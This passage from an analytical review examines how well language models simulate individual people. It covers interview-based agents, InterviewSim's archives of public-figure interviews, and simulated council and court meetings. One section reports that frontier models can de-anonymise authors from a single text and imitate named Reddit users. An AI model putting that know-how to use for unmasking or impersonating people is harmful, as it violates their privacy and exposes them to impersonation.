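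If $a$ is the simulation's accuracy, $b$ the accuracy of the most common answer and $r$ the retest agreement, there are two natural scores:

$$\text{ratio to retest} = \frac{a}{r}, \qquad \text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{a-b}{r-b}.$$

For interviews, the first gives 69.4 / 79.5, or 87 per cent. The second gives (69.4 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 10.1 / 20.2, or 50 per cent.

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | Ratio to retest | Share of the gap closed |
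|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Claude, demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Claude, interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Claude, other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Claude, interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned open model, interview and survey answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| Participants, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The ratio makes every method look good, because a program that gives all 1,052 people the same answers already scores 75 per cent. A simulation at 87 per cent adds only 12 points to that. The share of the gap is a better score for imitating an individual, because it gives zero to a method that can't tell one person from another. By that score, a demographic description of the kind used in many earlier studies comes close to zero here.

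The 85 per cent in the 2024 paper was the agents' raw accuracy (68.85 per cent) divided by the participants' retest consistency (81.25 per cent), on all 177 questions. The abstract of a later version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* gave 83 per cent for interviews, 82 for surveys and 86 for both. The 2026 paper reports the raw accuracy next to the retest figure and moves the ratios to an appendix.

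The fine-tuned model was Qwen3.5-27B, presumably in its assistant-tuned form, since it scored 69.0 per cent on the same material before fine-tuning. The team trained it on other participants' answers to the same questions. Most of its success still depended on information about the individual, because a version trained and tested with demographics alone reached only 62.2 per cent. This kind of training is not possible for a question nobody has answered yet.

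Better models have also improved accuracy. On 50 of the participants, with the same prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol was 5 points more accurate than GPT-4o and did as well as Claude Opus 5.5.

### Is the retest figure a ceiling?

The retest figure is a sensible target, but a simulation can exceed it. Suppose Ruth Alder, the fictional retired judge, answers yes to a question on 80 per cent of days and no on the others. If her answers on two days are independent, they agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A simulation that always predicts yes is right 80 per cent of the time, which is higher than her own consistency. Something similar happened with GPT-4o, whose accuracy on whether participants had a supervisor at work was 105 per cent of their own consistency.

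The figure may also be a little too high, because two weeks is short enough for people to remember what they said. On 108 of 131 questions, participants' consistency was higher than the reliability that other researchers had estimated from GSS interviews two years apart. The sample had also lost people who were harder to predict. Simulations of those who skipped the second round were about 4 points less accurate, although the advantage of interviews and surveys over demographics was almost the same for them.

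Correlations, like percentages, need careful interpretation. On the personality questionnaire, the simulation based on demographics had a correlation of 0.73 with participants' scores, but its average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as from giving everyone the average score. The correlation is calculated across each person's five traits, so a model can do well just by rating everyone as more agreeable than neurotic, which is how most people rate themselves. Interviews raised the correlation to 0.83 and cut the error to 0.57, and adding survey answers reduced the error to 0.47. Participants' own error on the retest was 0.30.

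### Simulating the person or the type

Park and colleagues had Claude answer with no information about anyone, then checked whether each simulation's answers were closer to these generic answers or to the person's. They used this check instead of the related swap test proposed in earlier sections.

When given demographics, the simulation agreed with the generic answers 75 per cent of the time and with the real person 61 per cent of the time. When given the interview and survey answers, it agreed with the generic answers 64 per cent of the time and with the person 73 per cent of the time. When it differed from a generic answer, it matched the person 67 per cent of the time.

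They also compared each simulation with what Claude predicted for someone of the same age, sex, race, ideology and party. The combined simulation agreed with the real person slightly more often than with this stereotype, by 3.6 points. The simulation with only the interview agreed slightly more often with the stereotype, by about 3 points. So Claude was using information about individuals, but a two-hour interview alone wasn't enough to stop it from relying on the stereotype. A full swap test, which would use a real interview instead of a list of traits, would be even harder.

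### Eight distortions and how far they shrank

A simulation can predict individuals fairly well and still misrepresent them as a group. The team measured eight such distortions, most of which other researchers had already reported, and compared simulations based on demographics with ones based on the interview and survey answers.

| Distortion | What it measures | Demographics | Interview and survey | People | Share of the gap closed |
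|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean bias | How far average answers are from people's, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Variance compression | Spread of answers relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Distributional distance | Wasserstein distance, in answer options | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Over-constraint | Average strength of the correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
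| Dimensionality collapse | Share of all variation that lies along a single dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Ideological sorting | Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Effect-size inflation | Size of experimental effects relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Hyper-rationality | How much closer choices are to the most profitable one than people's were | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

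Richer information narrowed seven of the eight gaps by between 46 and 64 per cent. The median reduction across all eight was 53.5 per cent, and no gap closed completely.

Any method that makes best guesses would produce some of the remaining distortion. The team trained gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard statistical method, to predict each GSS answer from the person's other survey answers and demographics. The trees' predictions had 0.85 of the human spread, about the same as Claude's 0.87. But the opinions of Claude's simulated people were more tightly connected than those the trees predicted, so some of the over-constraint comes from the language model.

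Over-constraint and ideological sorting matter most for imitating one person. In the 2024 analysis, GPT-4o's notes on one participant describe a Republican who strongly supports the party on immigration but also supports abortion rights and legal marijuana. A model that relies too heavily on his party affiliation will make his views on abortion and marijuana match the party's. In a simulated deliberation, it could also remove the conflicts he would have to think through, so the simulation would reach a conclusion more easily than he would.

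The inflated effects are the largest remaining distortion. In one experiment, people expected to be less upset about missing a bonus if a coin toss had decided it than if another person had. The effect was 0.37 standard deviations (Cohen's $d$) among participants and 2.71 among the simulations given interviews and surveys. A simulated Ruth might overreact to a consideration that would move the real Ruth only slightly.

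### Why the economic games defeated the method

In the games, participants decided how much money to give, share, return or risk, and the researchers put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1. Guessing the average choice for everyone gives an error of 0.28, and participants' own error on the retest was 0.21. The simulations' errors were between 0.27 and 0.29 whatever information Claude had, so even with the interviews they were only about as accurate as guessing the average.

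The 2024 paper reported that the simulations' correlation with people's choices was 0.66 times people's correlation with their own retest, which obscured much of this failure. The simulations' correlation depends mainly on predicting which games lead people to hand over more money. Within each game, the correlation averaged only 0.11 for the interview simulations, compared with 0.04 for the demographic simulations and 0.44 for people's own retest.

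In the public goods game, four players each receive 4 dollars, the experimenter doubles whatever they put into a common pot, and all four share the pot equally. Each dollar contributed therefore returns only 50 cents to the contributor. Participants contributed 74 per cent of their money on average. Claude contributed half without information about anyone, and 56 per cent with the interview and survey answers. In the prisoner's dilemma, simulations based on demographics cooperated 98 per cent of the time, while those given interviews and survey answers cooperated 70 per cent of the time, close to the participants' 64 per cent. The interviews made the overall rate more accurate, but still gave little idea of which people would cooperate.

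One reason is that the interviews contained almost nothing relevant. When Claude searched 200 transcripts for clues, it found a basis for inferring how someone would play in only 5.5 per cent of cases. Park and colleagues also suggest that people's accounts of their values may not reveal how they act when money or reputation is at stake. Ruth's interview, for example, might be a good guide to what she would argue but a poor guide to what she would give up for it. Both explanations are plausible. The first calls for better questions, and the second for records of what people have done.

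### Why interviews and surveys did equally well

Surprisingly, a two-hour interview and a list of survey answers gave almost the same accuracy, 69.4 and 69.3 per cent, though they helped with different questions. Interviews did better on background and work, by 4.6 points, and on religion, class and well-being, by 3.6. Survey answers did better on gender, sexuality and family, by 3.2 points, and on confidence in institutions, by 2.6. Each made up for some of the other's weaknesses, so combining them added more than 3 points.

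The team had Claude check how many of each person's GSS answers could be found in or inferred from their transcript. Transcripts contained 10.5 per cent of the answers outright, and 41.4 per cent counting those Claude could reasonably infer. For example, someone who said they had been on disability for about 17 years probably had no supervisor. But transcripts contained only 1 or 2 per cent of the answers about political and moral attitudes, where the model often had to work from broad clues. In one case, it inferred a participant's view on the death penalty from their remark that they were very liberal on almost everything.

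Surveys have an advantage in predicting attitudes because they often include a question similar to the one being predicted. For example, a model predicting someone's view of premarital sex had access to their answer about sex between teenagers. In a test with GPT-4o on 100 participants, survey answers scored 64.3 per cent when the researchers removed only the question being predicted, and 60.2 per cent when they removed the whole block of related questions. Interviews scored 64.0 per cent. The 2024 paper had also removed related questions, which is why it concluded that interviews were better than surveys.

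The stricter rule is more realistic for a simulated deliberation, because Ruth won't have answered questions similar to the ones she has never considered. Peng and colleagues' study of digital twins, from which Park and colleagues took distortions to test, supports this caution. Its twins had more than 500 survey answers each, but on 19 new studies they did barely better than twins given only demographics.

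The way people spoke made little difference to the score. When GPT-4o reduced each interview to bullet points, accuracy fell from 69.4 to 68.7 per cent. Removing 80 per cent of the questions and replies at random lowered it to 67.1 per cent, but kept about three quarters of the interview's advantage over demographics. For predicting survey answers, then, a page or two of facts works nearly as well as the person's own words. The words may still matter for imitating someone's reasoning, because the model can't use them when answering a multiple-choice question.

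### What separate answers leave out

The decision trees scored 72.6 per cent on the GSS, almost exactly as well as Claude did when given the interview and survey answers. The trees had the advantage of learning from about 840 other people's answers to each question. But they can't follow an argument or give a reason and still scored this well, so we can't tell from Claude's score whether it reasoned as the participants did.

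Making Claude reason for longer didn't help either. On 64 participants, accuracy over all 177 questions stayed between 72.3 and 72.4 per cent, whether Claude used a short prompt at medium effort, maximum effort, or a prompt that made it consider every option in turn. The limit on this task seems to be how much Claude knows about the person.

Two people can give the same survey answer for reasons that would later lead them to disagree. Suppose Ruth opposes the death penalty because courts convict innocent people, and her brother opposes it because he thinks the state should never kill. If a new technique made wrongful convictions impossible, Ruth might change her mind, but her brother would not. A simulation that gave Ruth her brother's reasons would match her survey answer but could miss this change.

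Errors can also build up in a deliberation, unlike in a set of separate questions. As a rough illustration, if a deliberation had ten decisions and the simulation matched Ruth on each with probability 0.728, independently of the others, it would match her on all ten only 4 per cent of the time ($0.728^{10}$). But by the same calculation, Ruth would repeat all ten of her own decisions two weeks later only 10 per cent of the time ($0.795^{10}$). In a real deliberation the decisions depend on one another, so one early mistake could spoil everything after it, or several routes could lead to the same conclusion. Either way, a simulation shouldn't be expected to match Ruth at every step, since she would rarely do so herself.

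It makes more sense to compare the range of conclusions, and by that measure Claude is too consistent. Given the same interview and survey answers twice, it repeated its GSS answers 95 per cent of the time, while the same participants repeated theirs 80 per cent of the time. Such consistency is good in a predictor, but a simulated deliberator should vary about as much as the person does. GPT-4o, given only the interviews, repeated its answers 79 per cent of the time, close to the human rate, but it may have varied at random on questions where the participants themselves were sure.

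The researchers could test reasoning more directly by asking similar participants why they hold a view, changing one relevant fact, and asking whether the view changes. The simulation would answer the same questions without seeing the participants' replies. A second session two weeks later would show how often people react to the new fact the same way twice.

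## Archived interviews with public figures: what more material buys

Few ordinary people will give a researcher more than the two hours that Park and colleagues asked for, but public figures have often answered questions on the record for years. InterviewSim, which researchers at Salesforce published in 2026, collected an average of 11.5 hours of interviews with each of 1,000 public figures and used them to test whether an imitation improves as the model sees more of what someone has said.

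### Predicting the newest interviews from the older ones

GPT-4.1 and then human annotators checked that each recording was a real one-to-one interview in which the target person answered the questions. That left 23,536 transcripts, which the team divided into 671,424 questions and answers. The number per person ranged from 28 to 4,259. The team removed fillers such as "um" and "you know", so the answers lost some of each person's manner of speaking.

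GPT-4.1, an assistant-tuned model, was tested on the newest fifth of each person's interviews. It had to answer each question as that person, with context drawn from the older interviews. The main comparisons cover 100 people with more than 1,000 earlier answers each.

| Prompt | What it adds to the question | Approximate length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Name alone | The person's name | 50 |
| Encyclopedia profile | A Wikipedia summary, or a longer extract | 200–500, or 2,500 |
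| Answers in date order | 100, 500 or 1,000 earlier questions and answers | 10,000, 45,000 or 90,000 |
| Most relevant answers | The 100 earlier exchanges closest to the new question | 10,000 |

A program found the relevant answers by using an embedding model to compare the new question with each earlier one. It measured the cosine similarity of each pair, which is close to 1 when two questions mean nearly the same thing, and put the 100 best matches in the prompt. A hybrid prompt that combined relevant answers with answers in date order scored almost the same as a prompt with relevant answers alone.

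### Three judges and four measures

Content similarity measures, on a scale from 1 to 5, how closely the ideas in the simulated answer match those in the real one. The contradiction rate is the share of simulated answers that conflict with a summary of facts drawn from the person's interviews. For personality match, a judge uses the simulated answers to rate the speaker low, neutral or high on five traits. The score is how often these ratings agree with the ratings of the real answers. The fourth measure is a multiple-choice quiz about facts from the interviews, which needs no judge.

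Three assistant-tuned models judged the first three measures separately. The table shows how much each score changed from the name-alone prompt. For contradictions, a negative number is an improvement.

| Measure | Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content similarity (points) | 100 most relevant | +0.25 | +0.40 | +0.35 |
| | 1,000 in date order | +0.07 | +0.41 | +0.27 |
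| Contradictions (percentage points) | 100 most relevant | −0.8 | −5.0 | −3.7 |
| | 1,000 in date order | −1.4 | −7.4 | −5.8 |
| Personality match (percentage points) | 100 most relevant | +7.4 | +3.8 | +4.6 |
| | 1,000 in date order | +4.6 | −1.6 | −9.6 |

The contradiction rate was lower with 1,000 answers than with the name alone under all three judges, but the rates differed between judges. With Claude as the judge, the rate fell from 19.9 to 12.4 per cent. With GPT-4o, it was only about 7 per cent even with the name alone. A contradiction rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which judge produced it.

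On personality, the judges disagreed about whether 1,000 answers helped. By Gemini's ratings, the match fell from 79.4 per cent with the name alone to 69.8 per cent with 1,000 answers, which is 48 more mismatches among 500 ratings (100 people, five traits each). Nearly all of the drop came between 100 and 500 answers. Answer length may be a factor, because the instructions for rating extraversion count unnecessary sentences, and even emojis, as signs of an extravert. If a long prompt made GPT-4.1 answer more briefly, a judge could mistake the shorter answers for a change of personality. The team could check this by trimming the real and simulated answers to the same length before rating them.

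People also found the judging difficult. Two annotators disagreed on 30 per cent of 300 comparisons of content and on 17 per cent of 300 checks of factual consistency. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a more basic skill, identifying which character in a novel, script or video is speaking. People were right 90.8 per cent of the time, and the models of 2025 were much less accurate.

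Model judges seem to be more accurate when they assess one aspect of a reply at a time. In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026), a Qwen model that gave each reply one overall score ranked the faithful reply above the unfaithful one about 72 per cent of the time on a difficult test. Judging task, stance or style separately raised this to 77–79 per cent. Stance matters most for a simulated deliberator, and none of InterviewSim's four measures isolates it.

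### Ten relevant answers or a hundred random ones

Choosing relevant answers mattered more than adding more of them. In a separate comparison, the 10 most relevant answers gave a content score of 3.46, the 100 most relevant gave 3.52, and 100 picked at random gave 3.38. All three scores fall between 3, which the judge's instructions define as some overlap with key information missing, and 4, which means the main points are there.

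A large archive was better for facts. On the quiz, the 100 most relevant answers improved accuracy by 1.80 percentage points over the name alone, and 1,000 answers in date order improved it by 3.35. InterviewSim attributes this to the search by relevance, which finds passages with the right theme and tone but can miss the fact that the answer needs. Suppose an interviewer asks Ruth Alder, the fictional retired judge, how she copes with criticism. The search would find her other remarks about criticism, but it might miss the interview about her schooldays in which she mentioned the brother who used to mock her. GPT-4.1 might then write that she was an only child.

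Beyond 500 answers, more material also added few useful facts. Going from 100 to 500 answers cut Claude's contradiction rate by 3.5 percentage points, while going from 500 to 1,000 cut it by only 0.3. An encyclopedia profile made little difference on most measures, presumably because GPT-4.1 had already learned Wikipedia's information about famous people.

Fine-tuning on the interviews taught models to copy people's style but harmed factual consistency. This is roughly what one would expect, because a person's favourite phrases and usual sentence length recur in hundreds of answers, so each training step reinforces them, while the name of a school may come up only once. The fine-tuned model learns to answer in the person's confident voice whether or not it has learned the fact. If the transcript is in the prompt, the model can copy the name instead of having to recall it from its weights.

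For simulated deliberation, a fixed file of biographical facts and settled commitments could stay in the prompt throughout, while a search adds Ruth's most relevant past reasoning at each step. The hybrid's unremarkable scores are a reason not to expect too much from this, although InterviewSim tested only single answers.

### What the model already knew

GPT-4.1 answered about 86 per cent of the quiz questions correctly when the prompt identified the person only by name, although it was told to use only the supplied information. Whether a model can follow such an instruction is an open problem. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) attempts to measure how much of a model's existing knowledge leaks into simulated users.

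Memory may not explain most of that 86 per cent, though. If it did, accuracy should be higher for people with more public interviews. Among all 1,000 people, accuracy was 86.4 per cent for a group averaging 74 earlier answers and 85.8 per cent for the group averaging 1,375. Many of the questions may be guessable. In a three-option version, GPT-4.1 was right 88 per cent of the time when the correct option was the longest and 80 per cent when it wasn't. Removing the names from the quiz would show how much the name contributes.

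The researchers divided the 100 people into thirds by the number of earlier answers, as a stand-in for fame, and found that relevant answers helped all three groups about equally. They also split the test questions at 1 June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended. Relevant answers still improved content similarity on the later questions, by 0.21 to 0.36 points depending on the judge.

On the earlier questions, however, the improvement was 0.52 to 0.70 points, about twice as large. A celebrity's old answers in the prompt may help a model reproduce a later interview from its training data. The earlier questions may also come from people whose interviews are closer together in time, which would make their answers easier to predict. Either way, the improvement on questions from after the cutoff is the better guide to what exemplars add, though even there a celebrity may be repeating a story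 from years before.

More recent models know a surprising amount about much less famous people. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2, an assistant-tuned model, named the account behind 69 per cent of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts and comments in the same forum over the past year. It also named the reviewer for 55 per cent of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Nobody had published those reviews, so the model can't have memorised them and must have recognised the reviewers from their other writing or their interests.

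A model that recognizes a writer can also imitate them. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a Reddit username and a forum name, but no sample of the user's writing, and had it write two comments in that user's style. They then asked the same model who had written the comments.

| Accounts | Imitations attributed to the target |
|---|---|
| Rated familiar, and identified from real comments | 74 of 166 (45%) |
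| Rated familiar, but not identified | 9 of 219 (4%) |
| Not rated familiar, but identified | 5 of 31 (16%) |
| Neither | 0 of 149 |

Opus 5.5 judged its own work, so it could have been recognising its own caricature of a user, and a human reader might not have been fooled. But the last row gives reason to doubt that results about celebrities apply to a private person like Ruth, for whom a model would have only the prompt to work from.

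The same experiments suggest a better check on memory than counting interviews. Before showing the model anything else, a researcher can ask it to rate its familiarity with the person from 0 to 3. On Reddit, this rating was a better predictor than recent activity of which accounts Opus 5.5 could identify. A researcher could repeat the InterviewSim comparison with people the model rates at 0, or Ruth could change her name and a few place names in her transcripts to see whether the answers get worse.

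### Simulating people who did not volunteer

The participants in Park and colleagues' study agreed to take part and were paid. InterviewSim used only public recordings of interviews that people had given to journalists and broadcasters. The researchers withheld the transcripts and the list of names, and replaced names in the paper with anonymous labels, citing the risk of impersonation. They released the procedure for building the collection, so other teams can assemble their own.

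These precautions are sensible but limited. One example question printed in the paper names a film director and a fellow actor, which is enough for many readers to guess who was answering. Publishing the procedure also makes it easier to simulate anyone with enough interviews online. Withholding transcripts can't remove what a model has already learned, as the Reddit imitations show.

### When the person has changed their mind

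A simulation built from older interviews can be faithful to the person as they were then and still fail a test based on newer ones. InterviewSim treats each person as unchanging. When checking for contradictions, it instructs the judge to be lenient because opinions evolve. This is fair to the simulation, but it means the contradiction rate mostly reflects contradictions about facts.

GPT-4.1's answers about motivations and values contradicted the record less than 3.5 per cent of the time, while its answers about matters such as birth dates and family did so more than 17 per cent of the time, even with relevant answers in the prompt. The researchers explain that people can express the same value in many ways without conflict. A vague statement about the importance of honesty rarely contradicts anything, so GPT-4.1 could score well on values without being able to predict how the person would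 choose between honesty and loyalty. Its errors about values tended to reverse what the person believed.

*Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) gives some idea of how quickly old evidence goes out of date, though for groups rather than individuals. Personas built from Americans' privacy behaviour in 2014 scored 0.676 at matching the distribution of answers in a 2023 survey, below the baseline of 0.780. A perfect match would score 1. Attitudes were more stable than behaviour over the same period, so old material should be a better guide to what Ruth thinks than to what she would do.

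Archived interviews could show how much a person's answers change over time, which InterviewSim doesn't measure. Journalists often ask a celebrity the same question years apart. The earlier answer could be scored as if it were a simulation of the later one, much like a retest in a survey. This would also show whether GPT-4.1 does any better than repeating an old answer.

### Questions they never discussed

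InterviewSim sorted 30,355 test questions by their similarity to the closest earlier question put to the same person. The next table shows the benefit of supplying the person's 100 most relevant answers over supplying the name alone, for the least similar and most similar quarters of the questions. Each range covers the results from the three judges.

| Measure | Least similar quarter | Most similar quarter |
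|---|---|---|
| Content similarity (points) | +0.14 to +0.24 | +0.45 to +0.67 |
| Contradictions (percentage points) | −1.8 to +0.8 | −9.8 to −2.7 |
| Quiz accuracy (percentage points) | +1.4 | +3.4 |

The benefit remains on unfamiliar questions, but it is roughly a third as large for content, and GPT-4o counted slightly more contradictions. The least similar quarter of questions is also an easy version of the problem, because a chat-show question can be new to someone and still concern their work or childhood. A long deliberation may reach questions that nobody has ever been asked.

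In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested simulations of ordinary people on material their interviews had not covered. Homeowners talked for about half an hour about buying windows and doors, then rated real advertisements. On a scale where 1 means perfect prediction, simulations of the people an AI had interviewed scored 0.731 with demographics alone and 0.743 with the interview. Adding the person's rating of one similar advertisement, with their reasons, raised the score to 0.787, a gain more than three times as large as the interview's.

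The simulations also reasoned more analytically than the people did. On a scale from 0 (intuitive) to 4 (analytical), participants' explanations of their reactions to mailed advertisements averaged 1.31 and the simulations' averaged 2.18. Deng and colleagues found that predictions were more accurate when the simulated reasoning resembled the person's own, even after allowing for how much relevant information the interview contained.

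A detailed biography can make a wrong answer harder to spot. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), models prompted to reason as real politicians sometimes used true details of a politician's life to argue plausibly for a position the politician had not taken. A reader who knows that Ruth once freed a wrongly convicted man would find it natural for a simulated Ruth to cite his case as a reason to oppose the death penalty, even though the real Ruth might have concluded from it that the appeals system works.

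Anyone who wants a simulation of Ruth to deliberate about something new should spend the interview time on similar problems and ask for her reasons as well as her conclusions. They should keep some of those answers out of the prompt to test the simulation, including a few on the subjects furthest from anything else she has discussed. During the deliberation, a program could measure how similar each new question is to her nearest real answer. If the similarity falls below the range in which the simulation has passed its tests, they should ask Ruth herself.

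## Judges, councillors and school board members in simulated meetings

Meetings are closer than interviews to what a simulated deliberator would have to do. People in a meeting object to each other, change the subject, run short of time and vote, while an interviewer rarely argues back. *Point of Order* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2025) used recordings of three public bodies to have language models simulate whole meetings between the real members. Fine-tuning made the simulated members sound more like the people they represented, but the study has much less evidence on whether they reached the decisions those people would have reached.

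### From video calls to named transcripts

All the recordings are public Zoom calls, most of them long and with many speakers.

| Public body | Meetings | Words | Members the researchers tried to recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| District of Columbia Court of Appeals | 10 | 193,712 | 6 judges |
| Albemarle County School Board, Virginia | 32 | 594,253 | 7 board members |
| Waipā District Council, New Zealand | 80 | 933,272 | 8 council members |

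Automatic transcripts of such calls usually label people "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2", and the labels don't carry over from one recording to the next. A model trained on them can't learn that the same person spoke in March and in June. But Zoom highlights the tile of whoever is talking, and the tile shows a name. A program examined one video frame per second, found the highlighted tile and read the name on it. A speech-recognition model transcribed the audio, and the program assigned each stretch of speech to the person highlighted at that moment. It then merged different spellings of the same name. Paid workers who checked the results identified the right speaker for 98.5 per cent of remarks, and confirmed 95.3 per cent of the links between recordings.

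Some people speak far more than others. Graham Paige, who chairs the school board, made 3,343 of its members' 6,658 remarks, while Ellen Osborne made 60.

### A five-part prompt, or training on the transcripts

The prompt had five layers. The first was a profile of the person written by GPT-5, an assistant-tuned model, which read the person's 25 longest speeches, noted their goals, tone, beliefs and firm limits, and condensed these notes into at most three short paragraphs. The second layer contained sample utterances from the transcripts. The third gave statistics about the person's behaviour, which for Paige were an average reply length of about 45 words, questions in about 60 per cent of replies and a mildly positive mood. The fourth listed the meeting's topics and participants, and the fifth specified which person the model should play.

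Merrill and Srivastava compared this prompting with fine-tuning on the transcripts. They trained the model to use the preceding conversation to predict what the target person said next. The fine-tuned models also received the prompt.

None of the three models, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B, seems to have been a base model. Merrill and Srivastava call the versions without fine-tuning "pretrained", but an earlier version of their paper describes the Llama and Qwen models as instruction-tuned, and OpenAI released GPT-OSS only as an assistant-tuned reasoning model. The study therefore compares two ways of making an assistant-tuned model imitate someone. A base model could simply continue the transcript of a public meeting, an ordinary kind of document, but the study doesn't test this.

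Half of the comparisons also used action tags, which are labels at the start of a remark that describe what it does, such as proposing a motion, asking for clarification or calling a vote. The school board's set includes tags for conceding a point and for changing one's mind after discussion. GPT-5 assigned the tags, and the majority of human annotators agreed with it on 81.5 per cent of remarks.

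The study's most prominent result is a drop in perplexity from 20.37 to 6.64 after fine-tuning with tags. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the real remarks. Much of the improvement probably comes from the tags, which reveal something about the words the model has to predict. GPT-5 chose each tag after reading the words it describes, and the tag appears before those words, so it indicates in advance that a question or a motion is coming. Tags alone lowered perplexity to 14.37, and fine-tuning alone lowered it to 10.31.

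In a simulated meeting, there is no real remark to take the tag from, and the benefit of tags almost disappears. With tags, the fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models were slightly easier to recognise as the right speaker, and GPT-OSS was slightly harder. Tags also didn't make the fine-tuned models call more votes.

### Could it be this person, and could it be anyone else?

Recognition is the study's main test of imitation, and it takes two forms. The classifier fool rate measures whether a remark could plausibly come from the target person. For each member $s$, the researchers trained a classifier $C_s$ to separate that member's real remarks from everyone else's. If the simulated member makes $N_s$ remarks $x_1, \dots, x_{N_s}$, the fool rate is the share that the classifier accepts:

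$$\text{CFR}(s) = \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{i=1}^{N_s}\mathbb{1}\left[C_s(x_i) = 1\right].$$

Speaker attribution accuracy is a stricter test. A single classifier predicts which member each simulated remark is meant to come from, and the score is the share of remarks it gets right. Suppose all seven simulated board members say, "I think we should hear from staff before we decide." If any of them would plausibly say that, all seven could pass the first test. But the attribution classifier gives identical remarks the same name, so it can be right about only one of the seven.

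Merrill and Srivastava do not report a chance level for attribution, but it follows from the number of members. Random guessing would be right one time in six for the judges, one in seven for the board and one in eight for the council, or 14 per cent on average. The published accuracy of the classifiers also gives a ceiling, because they make mistakes about real people too. These are the results for simulated meetings with tags, between those two limits:

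| Source of the remarks | Fool rate | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Real remarks by other people (fool rate) or random guessing (attribution) | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| GPT-OSS, prompted | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Llama, prompted | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Qwen, prompted | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| GPT-OSS, fine-tuned | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Real remarks by the person | 0.88 | 0.64 |

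The top and bottom rows are averages calculated from the classifiers' precision and recall. Like the main results, they leave out four members whose real remarks the attribution classifier could not reliably recognise.

Prompting alone barely worked. The attribution scores were about what guessing would give, and GPT-OSS's remarks fooled the classifiers no more often than other people's real remarks did. Fine-tuning helped all three models. The best of them, Qwen, closed a little over a third of the gap between guessing and the real person's score, and GPT-OSS closed about a tenth. Results varied a lot between the three bodies, with a standard error of 0.14 on Qwen's 0.33.

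The fool rate has to be compared with how often the classifier accepts other people's remarks, because some of the classifiers are easy to fool. The one for Judge Deahl accepted 94 per cent of the judge's real remarks, but also about 56 per cent of other people's, so a simulated Deahl could score above 0.5 by sounding like anyone in the courtroom. The classifier for Paige accepted 87 per cent of his remarks and only about 8 per cent of other people's, so the same score would be much stronger evidence that a simulated Paige sounded like him.

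### Which parts of the prompt mattered

The researchers also removed parts of the prompt and measured recognition again. The scores for fine-tuned models are higher here than in the simulated meetings, apparently because the models were replying to held-out passages of real conversation. These are the attribution scores with tags, averaged over the three models and three bodies:

| Removed from the prompt | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
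|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Sample utterances | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Behavioural statistics | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Profile, samples and statistics | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Meeting topics | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| The whole prompt | 0.09 | 0.22 |

Merrill and Srivastava's figures don't support their claim that prompted models become much less recognisable without persona information. Removing all three personal layers slightly raised attribution and left the fool rate at 0.32. Removing the list of topics made the results much worse.

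One explanation is that the model could still see the person's name and the preceding conversation, which may have included several of their real remarks. A profile of 200 tokens or fewer might have added little. The topics may also have helped for the same reason as in the news-sorting experiment described earlier, where most of the benefit of a person's own history came from its subject matter.

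The behavioural statistics made the fine-tuned models worse. A real person might ask questions in 60 per cent of their remarks, but when they ask depends on what others have said, and the percentage doesn't capture that. A model that treats the number as an instruction may add questions where the person wouldn't ask one. Tuned models in the Berkeley experiments made a similar mistake when they recited the preferences on their list. Without the statistics, the profile and samples seem to have helped the fine-tuned models, which scored 0.61 with them and 0.46 without.

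If the two sets of scores are comparable, they also suggest that a fine-tuned persona weakens when it talks only to other models. With the same full prompt, the fine-tuned models averaged 0.45 in this test and 0.28 in the simulated meetings. In a real conversation, other people's remarks help keep the model in character because they are replies to what the target person actually said.

### The first tenth of a meeting and the last

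Each simulated meeting began with an opening prompt, an agenda and a list of participants. The models then took turns in a fixed order. A simulated clock advanced one minute per remark, plus one minute per 100 words, until the meeting's time ran out. To test whether members stayed recognisable, Merrill and Srivastava compared how well remarks could be attributed to the right member in the first and last tenths of each meeting.

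The average absolute change was 0.128 for prompted models and 0.080 for fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned version changed less in 12 of 18 matched comparisons, which cover three models and three public bodies, with and without tags. This is weak evidence of a general improvement, since 18 coin tosses give at least 12 heads about 12 per cent of the time.

The difference in the averages also comes from four large drops in the simulated court. Prompted GPT-OSS lost 0.448 with tags and 0.383 without, and prompted Qwen lost 0.302 and 0.353. After fine-tuning, the changes in those four cases were between −0.034 and +0.160. In the other 14 comparisons, the average change works out at about 0.058 for prompted models and 0.072 for fine-tuned ones. So fine-tuning seems to have prevented the large drops in the court, but it didn't make the members steadier elsewhere.

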